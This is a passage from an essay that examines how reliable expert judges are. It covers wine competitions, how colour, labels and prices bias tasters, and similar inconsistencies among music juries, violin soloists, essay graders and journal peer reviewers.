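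The reversal is very small. According to the model, a judge choosing between the two wines would pick the Meursault with a probability of 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.24), or 53%. Nine judges are too few to distinguish that from a coin toss, so it is probably fairest to say the two wines tied. The result is much clearer at the bottom of the list, where the model gives the last-placed wine, from David Bruce, almost no chance of being anyone's favourite. A statistical test also rejects the hypothesis that the rankings as a whole were random.

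The model also ignores the size of the gaps between scores, which Bodington himself counts as a flaw in other methods based on ranks. And because it assigns one set of probabilities to all the judges, it can't represent opposite tastes. For the six judges in the invented example, it gives the wine in between a 41% chance of being first choice and the other two 29% each, although no judge put that wine first. A mixture of several such models could in principle give each group its own probabilities, but a panel of five is far too small to estimate them.

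De Nicolò and Dubois keep the scores but put them on a common scale. They subtract each judge's average from that judge's scores and divide by the judge's standard deviation, which shows how far each wine was above or below the judge's usual mark. They average these figures across the jury and convert the result back to the competition's scale. The red wines in their data averaged 87.1 with a standard deviation of 3.6, so a red that came one standard deviation above its judges' usual marks would get 90.7.

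De Nicolò and Dubois tried this on 124 white and 340 red wines from the 2022 Citadelles du Vin, a French competition, with medals for roughly the top quarter. Eight of the 31 white medallists and about a third of the red medallists lost their medals to other wines. The spread of the scores also fell by about a quarter, which they see as reducing the risk to producers from being assigned to one jury rather than another. But a smaller spread isn't an improvement in itself, since giving every wine the same score would also reduce the spread.

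Whether the new medallists deserved their medals depends on why the juries' averages differed. For reds, the averages ranged from 81.4 to 91.0. Standardising removes the whole difference, which is right if the juries differed in strictness and wrong if one of them got better wines. Each jury had at least 12 reds. If organisers had assigned the wines at random and all the juries had been equally strict, the highest and lowest averages would typically have been less than four points apart. So strictness, or something else that affected a whole jury, probably explains much of the gap. A competition that gives each jury a different region or grape couldn't assume the same about a gap between its juries.

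De Nicolò and Dubois then group the wines into classes to avoid giving different medals to wines that the judges couldn't really tell apart. For each jury, they calculate the smallest statistically significant difference between two wines' average scores, which averages about two points across juries. They divide every wine's score by a unit based on this difference, round down, and put wines with the same result in the same class. When they adjusted the unit to keep the total number of medals the same, the golds fell from six to one for the whites and from 17 to six for the reds.

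This is stricter, but it doesn't do what they want. They say that a wine with 91 points is not significantly better than one with 89.5, but with a unit of two points, 91 gives 45 and 89.5 gives 44, so the wines fall into different classes. Any system that awards medals by dividing a continuous scale will separate some wines that are practically equal. Publishing each wine's score with a margin of error would avoid this, although it would look less attractive on a bottle.

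Differences between competitions would be easier to reduce. A wine with 92 points would win a grand gold at the Concours Mondial de Bruxelles, a gold at Mundus Vini and only a silver at the Decanter World Wine Awards. Decanter gives medals to about 82% of its entries and the other two to about 30%. De Nicolò and Dubois recommend that competitions disclose what percentage of wines can win a medal and how they standardise scores. That would help buyers understand what a medal means at each competition, but two juries could still give the same wine different scores.

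## How colour, labels and prices change what experts report

Adding judges to a panel doesn't remove an error they all make for the same reason, and expectations are a likely cause of such errors. People who see that a wine is red expect it to smell of red fruit, and they expect to enjoy a wine with a famous label. An expectation effect is a change in what people perceive or report because of a cue like these. Experimenters measure it by changing the colour or the label and keeping everything else the same, as far as they can.

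### The white wine that was dyed red

The most famous of these experiments, reported in *The Color of Odors* (Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu, 2001), tested 54 undergraduates from the faculty of oenology, the science of winemaking, at the University of Bordeaux. People usually describe the tasters as experts who drank a dyed white wine and took it for a red. Gambero Rosso's *Visual cues can be deceptive*, for example, reports that the colour misled "even the most refined experts".

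The students came to two sessions, a week apart. In the first, they each compared a white Bordeaux with a red one, listed words for what they smelled, and said which wine had each smell more strongly. In the second, they got their own lists back in alphabetical order and two new glasses, one of the same white wine and one of that wine dyed red with grape pigment. They again had to assign every word to one glass or the other. Words for red wine, such as cherry and blackcurrant, mostly went to the dyed glass, and words for white wine, such as honey and lychee, to the undyed one.

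The two glasses smelled more or less the same, but the students couldn't give that as an answer, and nobody asked them whether the dyed wine was a red. A student who noticed no difference still had to assign "cherry" to one of the glasses, and the red one was a sensible guess. Bortolotti, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the apparent paradox of multisensory expertise*, therefore argue that the result doesn't prove that colour changed what anyone smelled. The experiment also had no untrained tasters to compare with the students, so it can't show whether training makes people easier or harder to fool. Even so, Spence (2020), in *Wine psychology*, cites it among the evidence that "even the wine experts" are easy to fool.

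Professionals contributed to the research only through their tasting notes. Morrot and colleagues took about 15,000 notes, from three wine publications and one winemaker, and used a program to group words that tend to occur together. The smells in the notes on red wines were mostly those of red or dark things, and the smells in the notes on whites were mostly those of yellow or pale things. The writers habitually described smells that matched the wine's colour, but they could see the wines, and red and white wines do smell different, so the notes can't show how much of the habit comes from colour.

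The dye may also have had a faint smell. To check, Morrot and colleagues gave 50 other people sets of three opaque glasses, with the dye as the only difference, and asked them to pick the odd one out. The participants were right in 120 of 300 trials, which Morrot and colleagues treat as no better than guessing. Guessing would produce about 100 correct answers, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 1/3 × 2/3), or about 8. The actual result was nearly two and a half standard deviations higher, and guessing would produce a score that high only about once in a hundred such tests.

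If each person either detected the dye or guessed, these figures imply that they detected it about one time in ten. Such a weak smell can't explain most of the result. But students training their sense of smell may have noticed it more often, and because they had to choose one glass, even a slight difference would have counted as much as a large one.

### Telling red from white in a black glass

People can usually tell red wine from white without seeing it, contrary to what the popular story suggests. Morrot and colleagues mention their own tests, in which people who only smelled the wine were right about 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

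In 2009, Ballester and colleagues gave wine experts and novices 18 French wines in dark glasses, six each of red, white and rosé, and asked them to sort the wines by smell alone. Spence cites the study as evidence that experts can group reds and whites correctly but struggle with rosés. The novices did just as well as the experts, which surprised the researchers.

In *Beyond Sight*, Coman, Luchian and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by using red and white wines made from the same black grapes. (Most black grapes have pale juice, so removing the skins early gives a white wine.) The 21 tasters had professional experience of wine or a tasting qualification. They drank from opaque glasses in dim light, and their ratings still separated the reds from the whites. Being able to taste the wines as well as smell them probably helped, because compounds from the skins give red wine a drying feel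 in the mouth.

### Who is easier to fool

Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003), in *The Nose Knows*, tested 29 wine experts in New Zealand. Twenty were wine judges, critics, winemakers or grape growers, and the others worked in the wine trade or were experienced connoisseurs. Each expert smelled a Chardonnay and a Pinot Noir and chose two words to describe the smell of each. They then smelled 16 more glasses and rated the strength of all four smells in every glass, from "absent" to "extreme". The glasses contained the two original wines, the Chardonnay dyed red, and the Chardonnay tinted gold to look older. They smelled each of these twice in clear glasses and twice in black ones.

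This design avoids the main problems with the Bordeaux experiment. The experts could say that a smell was absent or that two wines had it equally, and they also judged the wines in black glasses, which hid the colour.

The red dye made the experts less accurate. They gave the dyed Chardonnay lower ratings on their white-wine words when they could see it than when it was in a black glass. But even when they could see the colour, they rated their white-wine words above their red-wine words, so the dye did not lead them to describe the wine as a red. The gold tint had no detectable effect. Parr and colleagues suggest that a deeper gold makes people expect more butter and oak but less fresh fruit, and that these effects may have cancelled out.

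Parr and colleagues then repeated the test with 23 social drinkers. Seeing the dyed wine made no significant difference to their ratings. They rated the white-wine and red-wine words almost equally for this wine in both kinds of glass, so their descriptions had little accuracy for the dye to reduce. The dye affected the experts more, but they still described the wine better than the social drinkers did.

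Other evidence also suggests that experience makes colour more influential. Parr and colleagues cite a 1963 experiment by Pangborn, Berg and Hansen, who added food colouring to white wines and found that it changed experienced tasters' judgments of sweetness more than those of inexperienced drinkers. The largest test is a 2019 study by Wang and Spence, who gave 168 people a white wine, a rosé, and the white wine dyed to match the rosé. Spence lists 22 beginners, 62 intermediates, 79 experts and five people who didn't say. The experts said they worked in the wine trade or had at least five years of formal tasting experience.

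Everyone chose three words from a list for each wine's aroma and three for its flavour. Bortolotti and colleagues measured how similar each group's words were for different wines, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For aroma, the similarity between the dyed white and the real rosé was 0.89 for both experts and intermediates, while the similarity between the undyed white and the rosé was less than 0.5. The beginners' figures were 0.59 and 0.64, so the dye hardly changed their descriptions.

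The difference between the groups is less certain than it looks from these figures, because there were so few beginners. Bortolotti and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that the dye shifted the experts' aroma descriptions by 0.32 more than the beginners', with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.64. Grouping the words into the study's seven published categories gives an interval that excludes zero, but a result that depends on the grouping isn't very secure. The gap was also much smaller for flavour. As in New Zealand, the beginners described even the real rosé and the undyed white in similar terms, which left less room for a dye to mislead them. Colour probably sways experts more than beginners, but nobody has firmly established this.

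The tasters in the rosé study also seem to have sensed that something was wrong. They liked the dyed wine less than either genuine wine and found it harder to describe than the real rosé, but they still described it as having the smells of a rosé.

Twistel, Von Castell and Oberfeld-Twistel (2022), in *How to transform the odor of a white wine*, revisited the Bordeaux experiment using ratings instead of forced choices. Their tasters reported stronger red-wine smells in a white wine dyed red than in the same wine without dye, which supports the original finding. When tasting from black glasses, they also reported some red-wine smells in the white wine, though weaker than in a real red. The researchers suggest that the red colour draws attention to smells that are really there. If so, the tasters were exaggerating those smells rather than imagining them. The abstract doesn't say whether the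 tasters were experts, so the study is evidence about colour but not about expertise.

Nguyen and Durner (2024), in *Sensory Evaluation of Wine Aroma*, used no dye. A panel of experts rated the aromas of 48 red and white wines, first from black glasses and then from clear ones. Once they could see the wines, the experts generally reported more red fruit, dark fruit and oak in the reds and less in the whites. They generally reported less citrus, green fruit and stone fruit in the reds and more in the whites. Because the black glasses always came first, tasting the wines a second time might explain some of the change, but it wouldn't easily explain why reds and whites changed in opposite directions.

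It's less clear which set of ratings was more accurate. These colours were genuine, unlike a dye added to mislead, and might have helped the experts recognise smells they had missed. Nguyen and Durner conclude that words tied to colour don't help anyone assess aroma objectively. That may be too harsh, since a cue can make an assessment more accurate even if it makes it less independent.

### Why a better taster can be easier to fool

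People identify smells poorly without other clues, so it makes sense for a taster to combine what they smell with what they expect. Researchers on perception often model this as a weighted average:

estimate = w × expectation + (1 − w) × smell

w = noise² / (noise² + spread²)

Here "noise" is the standard deviation of the taster's errors when judging by smell alone, and "spread" is the standard deviation of the true values among wines of that colour. The expectation gets more weight when the smell is noisier, and also when colour predicts smell more closely, because the spread is then smaller.

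Suppose a taster rates red fruit from 0 to 10. Wines that look red average 7, with a spread of 2. An experimenter takes a white wine whose true level is 2 and dyes it red. The table shows how three tasters, some with a better sense of smell than others, would rate it.

| Noise in smell | Weight on colour | Average rating of the dyed white | Typical error on real reds, smell alone | Typical error on real reds, smell and colour |
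|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Using colour helps all three tasters judge real red wines, especially the one with the weakest sense of smell, but it makes them worse at judging the dyed wine. The middle taster's typical error on the dyed wine is about 2.7 with colour, compared with 2.0 from smell alone. Even so, this taster would do better to ignore colour only if more than about three in every eight red-looking glasses held a dyed white like this one. Hardly anyone dyes white wine red outside laboratories, so tasters have good reason to trust the colour.

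Under the same formula, experts could be both more accurate than beginners and easier to fool. For example, a beginner and an expert might have equally good noses, each with a noise of 2. The beginner sees only that a wine is pink, so the smells they expect have a spread of 4. The expert recognises a particular shade of salmon and knows what such wines tend to smell like, which reduces the spread to 1. The expert therefore gives colour a weight of 0.8, while the beginner gives it 0.2. On genuine wines, the expert's typical error is 0.9, compared with 1.8 for the beginner. But if both expect the same smell on average, a dye that matches the salmon shade will move the expert's estimate four times as far as the beginner's.

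Bortolotti and colleagues work this out more fully for the rosé study. In their model, strengthening a taster's learned link between colour and smell (from a correlation of 0.3 to one of 0.8) nearly doubles the taster's ability to tell the real rosé from the white. It also means that the dye moves the taster 69% of the way from the white to the rosé, up from 25%. A better sense of smell would reduce that shift to 11%. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern resembles the rosé study's findings.

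It also fits the lack of evidence that wine experts are more sensitive to smells in general, which Wang and Spence (2017) also noted in *Assessing the influence of music on wine perception among wine professionals*. Experts know which features of a wine go together, and a dye misleads them because they rely on that knowledge.

Bortolotti and colleagues admit that this explanation is still circular. They infer how strongly experts link colour and smell from how much the dye misleads them, then use that link to explain why the dye misleads them. To avoid this, someone would have to measure the link separately.

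It's also possible that colour changes only the words people choose, not what they smell. In experts' large vocabulary, "strawberry" goes with pink, so they may use the word when they see the colour. Morrot and colleagues thought the illusion arises when people put a smell into words. Researchers could settle the question by having tasters report smells without words, for example by adjusting a mixture until it matched the wine. If the dye still changed their answers, it would be affecting more than their choice of words. The existing colour experiments show that experts' descriptions are unreliable when someone tampers with the colour, but they don't show what the experts perceive.

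They also show little about judgments of quality. Most of the tasters described the wines and didn't grade them, and a judge could mistake a white wine's peach for cherry and still be right that the wine is good. Bortolotti and colleagues also mention a study of professionals assessing Pinot Noir in which colour was not a major factor.

### Labels, prices and places

A label or a price can affect judgements of quality more directly. Frédéric Brochet, one of the three Bordeaux researchers, served tasters the same ordinary red Bordeaux on two occasions, once from a bottle labelled as a grand cru and once from a bottle labelled as table wine. They praised its complexity and balance when they thought it was a grand cru, and found it weak and flat when they thought it was table wine. These tasters may well have been students, like those in Brochet's colour experiment, though retellings often call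 them experts.

Plassmann and colleagues (2008) studied the effect of price on 20 volunteers who drank wine occasionally and were not experts. The volunteers lay in a brain scanner and sipped what they believed were five Cabernet Sauvignons, each identified only by its price. There were only three wines, and two of them appeared twice at different prices, including a $90 wine that was also presented as a $10 one. The volunteers liked the same wine better at the higher price, and activity rose in a part of the brain associated with pleasantness. When they later tasted the wines without prices, the difference disappeared.

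The brain scans suggest that the volunteers weren't just saying what they thought a person of taste should say. The scans don't prove that the wine tasted different, because the same brain area may respond both to tasting a treat and to expecting one. The volunteers could have reported their pleasure accurately but mistakenly attributed it to the wine.

Caltech's *Wine Study Shows Price Influences Perception* defends the volunteers on much the same grounds one could use to defend a taster who relies on colour. It says that a single sip provides noisy evidence, so someone with good reason to expect a pleasant wine should take that expectation into account. The announcement adds that most people believe, "quite correctly", that price goes with quality.

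The defence depends on that belief, which looks doubtful for most drinkers. Goldstein and colleagues (2008) collected more than 6,000 blind tastings by Americans who didn't know the prices. On average, people without wine training liked the more expensive wines slightly less, while people with training did not and may have liked them a little more. An ordinary drinker who lets price influence their judgment therefore relies on a cue that predicts other people's taste better than their own. Experts have somewhat more reason to consider price, but only enough to justify giving it a small weight.

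Even the experts' advantage may not extend to every kind of wine. Spence describes an experiment by Harrar and colleagues in which 15 people tasted seven sparkling wines from black glasses, without knowing that they cost from about £18 to £400 a bottle. How much they liked a wine was unrelated to its price. Only four of the tasters were experts, though, so the result is better evidence about drinkers in general than about experts.

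Place names can affect ratings as prices do. Bodington summarises an experiment by Ashton (2014) in which tasters rated New Jersey wines higher when they thought the wines came from California, and Californian wines lower when they thought the wines came from New Jersey. Bodington calls the tasters judges but doesn't describe their training. The result is still useful because the labels moved the ratings in both directions, so the tasters can't simply have been more generous whenever they thought they knew where a wine came from.

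Cues much less explicit than a label, such as the sound of a bottle being opened, can also affect ratings. In another study that Spence reviews, 140 people with varying experience of wine tasted two similar Argentinian reds without seeing a price or a famous name. They rated a wine higher, and thought it better suited to a celebration, after hearing a cork come out than after hearing a screw cap crack open.

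Colour may sway experts more than novices, but the studies of prices and labels mostly used novices, students or mixed groups, so they can't show whether those cues sway experts more or less than other people. Experts know more about the quality a prestigious label implies, which could make labels influence them more, but they also have more practice at noticing when a wine falls short. The cue-weighting formula allows for either result.

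### What blind tasting leaves in

Hiding the label and the price easily removes their influence, and black glasses can hide the colour, but tasters may still guess the colour and be misled by their guess. In Nguyen and Durner's experiment, the experts rated three oaked Chardonnays in black glasses higher for red and dark fruit than the unoaked whites. Nguyen and Durner think the experts associated oak with red wine, concluded that these wines were red, and then reported the fruit they expected in a red.

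The scoring system can also influence judges. Bodington describes about 8,400 ratings on a scale that awards bronze, silver and gold medals at 80, 85 and 90 points. Scores just below those thresholds were unusually common. At another competition, scores clustered at nearly every multiple of five. The judges were probably deciding roughly what a wine deserved and then choosing a number to match.

Judges may use the first wine of a sequence as a reference and score the others around it. Bodington has only anecdotal evidence for this, but if it happens, every wine's score depends partly on which one came first. He also suggests that judges expect wineries to enter decent wines in competitions, which could draw their scores toward the middle of the range. If so, two judges could give a wine similar scores because they share this expectation, even if neither has tasted it very carefully.

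The surroundings may matter too. Spence reports an event at which nearly 3,000 members of the public drank the same Rioja under different lights and with different music. They found it fruitier under red light and with music chosen to suggest sweetness. That doesn't show how professionals would respond, but Bodington cites evidence that music can influence them too. Spence also describes an experiment in which flowers, pictures and coloured lighting made no difference to how 105 consumers rated red wine. A competition can largely deal with this problem by keeping the room the same for every wine, but it can't keep the judges' expectations the same, because they change from glass to glass.

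### Prejudice or relevant knowledge

A critic who prefers a wine because of its price fails Hume's demand for freedom from prejudice. It's harder to say whether an expert who smells strawberries in a dyed white wine fails it too. The expert has nothing against the wine and no stake in the result. They have drunk many rosés and remember what those were like, which is the practice Hume recommends. If the cue-weighting account is right, practice makes a critic more accurate in ordinary conditions but easier to mislead in unusual ones, so two of Hume's five marks, practice and freedom from prejudice, can conflict.

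In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume traces prejudice to general rules that people form rashly and keep applying despite the evidence. His example is the belief that an Irishman can't have wit, which people keep even while enjoying a witty Irishman's company. The tasters who marked down Californian wine when they thought it came from New Jersey seem to have made this mistake. They may have had some reason to expect less from New Jersey, but they had a good wine in front of them and gave the name too much weight. In terms of the formula, an expectation becomes a prejudice when its weight exceeds what its past accuracy justifies.

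Even a well-founded expectation can be out of place in a judge's report. Suppose a producer's reputation suggests that a wine deserves 90 points, the taste alone suggests 80, and the two are equally reliable. A critic who can see the label and combines them sensibly will report 85. But many readers know the producer's reputation too. If they average it with the critic's score, they get 87.5, because they have counted the reputation twice. A critic who tasted blind would have reported 80, and the readers would have reached 85 by themselves. Someone choosing a wine for dinner should use every clue available, but a judge is more useful to other people when reporting only what the label couldn't have told them. (Readers of a text labelled as written by a person or by an AI face a similar problem.)

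Judges may still need to know what kind of wine they are tasting. The philosopher Kendall Walton argued in "Categories of Art" (1970) that people must perceive a work as the right kind of thing to judge it correctly. He imagines a society that has no paintings but makes "guernicas", which are reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* and surfaces that bulge in different ways. Picasso's work looks violent and full of movement to people used to paintings, but this society would see it as an oddly flat guernica and might find it cold or lifeless. Its members could misjudge the work even after examining it closely.

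Walton argues that the correct category for a work depends partly on what the artist intended and on which categories the artist's society recognised. Nobody can discover these facts just by looking at the work, so a critic who knows nothing of its origin may be less able to judge it. Hume partly agrees, since he wants critics to put themselves in the position of a work's original audience.

Retsina is a Greek wine flavoured with pine resin. Even a careful judge with a delicate palate would probably call it faulty if they took it for an ordinary white. Dry sherry can have a smell that would count as a sign of spoilage in a young Chardonnay. In these cases, telling the judge what kind of wine it is makes a fair verdict possible rather than biasing it. Bodington questions whether judging is blind when the scoring form lists a wine's grape and sugar content, as the California State Fair's does.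 But Walton's argument gives organisers a reason to provide some of that information anyway.

Walton's argument about categories gives tasting organisers no reason to reveal a wine's price, because judges can learn from the price how much they are expected to admire the wine but not what kind of wine it is. Region is harder to classify. "Burgundy" names a style as well as a place, but in Ashton's experiment "New Jersey" seems to have worked mainly as a warning. A producer can also invent a category to excuse a bad wine, for instance by calling a sour, cloudy one "natural". Walton's conditions offer some protection, because the category has to fit the work's features and usually has to be one that the maker intended or that people at the time recognised. They offer little when the producer sincerely meant the wine to be sour.

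A competition could measure how much each piece of information matters by having judges score each wine several times. They would score it first completely blind, again after learning its style, and perhaps a third time after learning its producer and price. Judges could justify giving a retsina ten more points once they knew its style, because they would no longer treat the resin as a fault. They would find it much harder to justify adding ten points after learning a wine's price.

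## Whether the same failures appear in music and writing

Wine may be unusually hard to judge. A taster has to compare each glass with the memory of earlier ones, while their palate is getting tired. A reader can reread a story and give reasons that other people can check, such as that a sonnet has only thirteen lines. Music falls somewhere in between, since a live performance is soon over but a recording can be replayed. If wine judges fail mainly because of what wine does to the senses, judges of music should do better and judges of writing better still.

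### Judging the same thing twice

The closest musical equivalent of Hodgson's hidden triplets is an experiment that Maria Manturzewska ran after the 1960 Chopin Competition in Warsaw. The music psychologist Julia Kalenska-Rodzaj describes it in *Chopin 2025*, an interview with the Polish Press Agency. Manturzewska played the competition's jurors and other experts several contestants' recordings of one piece, the Polonaise-Fantaisie. The same recording came up several times, for example after a poor performance and again after a moderately good one. The experts didn't recognise it, and they gave it different scores depending on what they had just heard.

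Unlike a wine, which might change in the glass, a recording stays the same between hearings, so the inconsistency came from the listeners. They also disagreed with each other. On a scale from 1 to 25, the performance with the highest average received scores from 4 to 25, and the one with the lowest received scores from 1 to 22. The averages were still reliable, as they are for wine. Kalenska-Rodzaj doesn't say how much a typical juror's scores changed between hearings, so it's unclear whether the musicians were more consistent than wine judges.

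Examiners can reread the text they are marking, but they change their verdicts too. In *An Examination of Examinations* (1935), Philip Hartog and E. C. Rhodes had 14 examiners mark 15 history scripts and then mark them again a year or more later. The examiners changed their verdict (fail, pass or credit) in 92 of 210 cases, or 44%. The test was hard because the scripts had all originally received the same middling mark. An examiner's standards may also drift over a year, while the State Fair's judges had only minutes between glasses.

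### The luck of the draw

The Queen Elisabeth competition in Brussels has twelve finalists, two of whom play each evening. The organisers draw the order by lot before the competition begins. Since the draw has nothing to do with talent, finalists who play early should do as well on average as those who play late.

*The Queen Elisabeth Musical Competition* (Flôres and Ginsburgh, 1996) found that musicians who appeared first were less likely to finish near the top, while those who played on the fifth day were more likely to. *Efficiency and Inefficiency in the Ranking in Competitions* (Glejser and Heyndels, 2001) found that musicians in piano and violin contests from 1956 to 1999 ranked higher if they played later in the week or later on a given day. Playing on the closing night rather than the opening night raised a musician's ranking by about one place.

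Ginsburgh and van Ours (2003), in *Expert opinion and compensation*, used the draw to test whether a high rank itself helps a pianist's career. Pianists who do well in the competition have better careers, but that may be because they are better pianists. A lucky draw improves a pianist's rank without improving their playing, so if lucky pianists also have better careers, the rank itself must be helping. The data cover the 132 finalists of eleven piano competitions. Ginsburgh (2003), in *Awards, Success and Aesthetic Quality in the Arts*, reports that each place gained added about 2.4 points to a pianist's later rating by twelve critics, on a scale of 0 to 48.

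That estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way. It also treats the pianist's sex as part of the luck, which is doubtful because women may have had different careers whatever their rank. But if the result is even roughly right, it weakens the test of time, because critics' opinions of these pianists years later partly reflected chance.

Ginsburgh concludes that the finalists are probably not ranked by talent, but with an average shift of only one place, talent could still matter a great deal. He attributes the shift to the jury judging less severely as it becomes familiar with the new concerto that every finalist has to play. The orchestra may also play the concerto better by the end of the week. In that case the later performances really would be better, and the jury's mistake would be to credit the pianist.

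A new concerto can't fully explain why early players do worse, because they also do worse elsewhere. Asakawa, Nakamuro and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Does Order Distort Evaluation?*, found lower scores for early performers in Japan's largest piano competition from 2004 to 2022, especially among highly skilled performers. They suggest that judges avoid extreme scores until they know how good the field is. In 2023 they told randomly chosen groups of judges about the effect and its size, and found no strong evidence that the warning helped. Wine tasters, by contrast, seem to favour the first wine as well as the last, so organisers couldn't use a single rule to correct for order in both fields.

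### Picking winners from silent video

In *Sight over sound in the judgment of music performance* (2013), Chia-Jung Tsay gave people six-second clips of the top three finalists from ten classical competitions and asked them to guess who had won. Some got only the sound, some only silent video, and some both. Vogt, Gutzmann and Kopiez summarize her results alongside their own in *When eyes outvote ears* (2026). Tsay's participants with little experience of classical music picked the winner from silent video about half the time, compared with a third by chance, and professional musicians did no better. Accuracy was nearly as high when the video showed the performers only as moving outlines.

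Adding the sound brought both groups back down to chance. Scores were even lower with sound alone, and in one experiment 35 professionals picked the winner only 20.5% of the time. Guessing would give about 33%, so something in the clips must have led them to choose losers. This suggests that the result depends partly on which six seconds Tsay chose.

Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) tested this in *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*. With nine of Tsay's ten trios, they found the same pattern, though weaker. They then showed different clips in pairs, and people watching silent video no longer did better than chance. Finally, they paired winners with musicians eliminated in earlier rounds, and people did best when they could hear the music.

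| Clips and listeners | Silent video | Sound only | Both | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsay's clips, 103 professional musicians | 47.0% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 33.3% |
| Nine of Tsay's ten trios, 375 people (2018) | 38.7% | 29.7% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| Different clips in pairs, 300 people (2018) | 51.1% | 44.6% | 42.6% | 50% |
| Winners against early losers, 150 people (2018) | 45.2% | 68.4% | 63.6% | 50% |
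| Matched violin clips, 104 people (2026) | 50.5% | 35.1% | 38.0% | 33.3% |

Tsay's clips also differed in camera angle and in the music played, so viewers might have picked up on something other than the performer. Vogt and colleagues removed most of that problem by using semi-final performances from four violin competitions, so that the three violinists in each comparison played the same passage and were filmed in much the same way. People watching silent video still beat chance easily. But the study compared only four sets of three violinists, and other studies have had mixed results. *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* (2022) reused silent clips of ensembles from a later study by Tsay and found that people were right 35% of the time. In a 2025 study of Japanese brass bands, *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators' musical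 experience and auditory-visual integration*, brass band musicians did no better than chance from silent video, while other musicians were right 49.5% of the time.

The results fit together reasonably well if people fall back on what they see when performances sound about equally good. The Conversation made this point soon after Tsay's paper came out, objecting to her claim that people depend primarily on sight.

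The experiments count a guess as correct if it matches the original jury's verdict, but those juries could see the performers. Viewers who identify the winner from silent video may be responding to whatever swayed the jury, or to a real sign of good playing, since a violinist who moves with conviction may also phrase with conviction. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. It also isn't obvious that a jury should ignore what it sees, because people go to concerts partly to watch, whereas they don't usually drink wine for its price.

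### Old violins in the dark

Violinists have long believed that Italian violins from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, especially those by Antonio Stradivari, sound better than new ones. After players preferred new violins in an early blind test in an Indianapolis hotel room, the French soloist Hughes Borsarello objected that such instruments need a concert hall, and then helped the researchers design a better test. *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* (2014), by Claudia Fritz and colleagues, describes the new test. Ten well-known soloists tried six new violins and six old Italian ones, five of them by Stradivari, in two 75-minute sessions, one in a rehearsal room and one in a 300-seat hall. They wore dark goggles and used their own bows. Six of the ten chose a new violin when asked which they would take on tour in place of their own.

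The soloists also guessed the age of the instruments. According to Joseph Curtin Studios' *Stradivari in Paris*, an account by a violin maker who helped run the test, 33 of their 69 guesses were right, 31 were wrong and five were too vague to count. Audiences did no better. In *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2017), 55 listeners in Paris and 82 in New York compared three new violins with three by Stradivari, played behind a screen. The listeners thought the new violins carried better in the hall, and the New York audience, which also gave its preferences, generally liked them more.

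Critics can fairly object to the choice of instruments. The researchers picked the six old violins from nine and the six new ones from 15, so the new group was more heavily selected, and nobody can prove that these Stradivaris were among the best. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* also argues that live tests ignore fading memory and differences in loudness. It cites blind tests that favoured Stradivari, in which listeners could switch freely between recordings of the violins. Loudness does seem to have mattered, because the new violins were louder under the player's ear, but soloists have to fill a hall, so it's hard to call loudness irrelevant to a violin's quality.

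The soloists quickly separated violins they liked from violins they didn't, so these results don't show that they had poor judgment. Their main mistake was thinking they could hear a violin's age. Three soloists put the same Stradivari first and four rejected it outright, but a violin has to suit the player's hands and style, so this is a clear case of blameless difference.

### Graders with different standards

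Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton found similar differences among people grading essays. For *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (1961), they recruited 53 readers: college teachers of English, social science and natural science, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. Each reader sorted 300 short papers by college freshmen into nine piles by general merit, without being told what merit meant. Different readers put the same paper in different piles. About a third of the papers were placed in all nine, and every paper was placed in at least five. The typical correlation between two readers was 0.31, close to the figure for wine judges. English teachers agreed with each other somewhat more, at 0.41.

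To find patterns in the disagreement, the researchers then correlated the grades that each pair of the 53 readers gave the 300 papers, 1,378 pairs in all. They used factor analysis to look for groups of readers whose grades rose and fell together, and found five. To learn what each group valued, they classified thousands of comments that readers had written on the papers. One group cared most about ideas, another about organisation, and a third about what the researchers called flavor, meaning style, interest and sincerity. One of the remaining groups concentrated on mechanical errors, such as bad punctuation, and the other on word choice.

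An essay with original ideas and terrible spelling would therefore get a high grade from some readers and a low one from others, although all of them had read it accurately. Much of this disagreement seems blameless, since preferring a lively essay to a well-organised one is rather like preferring Ovid to Horace. But Hume also asks critics to judge whether a work achieves its purpose, and a reader who counts misplaced commas and ignores the argument doesn't do that. The readers had no purpose to judge by, so each supplied one. A college that said it was choosing students for a philosophy course could reasonably call some of the grades mistaken.

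The groups don't explain all the disagreement, since even English teachers agreed only modestly with one another. Nobody graded the papers twice, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was personal taste and how much was error. The 44% of verdicts that changed in the history examination suggest that error was a large part.

Unlike wine judges, reviewers of scientific manuscripts can reread the work and take weeks over it, and they must write down their reasons. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Lutz Bornmann, Rüdiger Mutz and Hans-Dieter Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17. If reviewers recommended acceptance half the time, they would agree on about 58% of manuscripts, compared with 50% by chance. Some disagreement is useful, because editors often choose reviewers for their different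 expertise. Like Sancho's kinsmen, a statistician and a historian may each find a real fault that the other missed.

Authors' names may influence reviewers as labels influence drinkers, but the best-known experiment on this is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. In 1982 Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported resubmitting twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, under invented names and institutions. Editors or reviewers spotted three, and the journals rejected eight of the other nine. Many people took this as proof of bias towards prestigious universities, but inconsistency alone could explain it. The journals rejected about 80% of what they received, and if they had decided at random at that rate, there would have been a 44% chance of at least eight rejections out of nine.

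### Poems without names, paintings without labels

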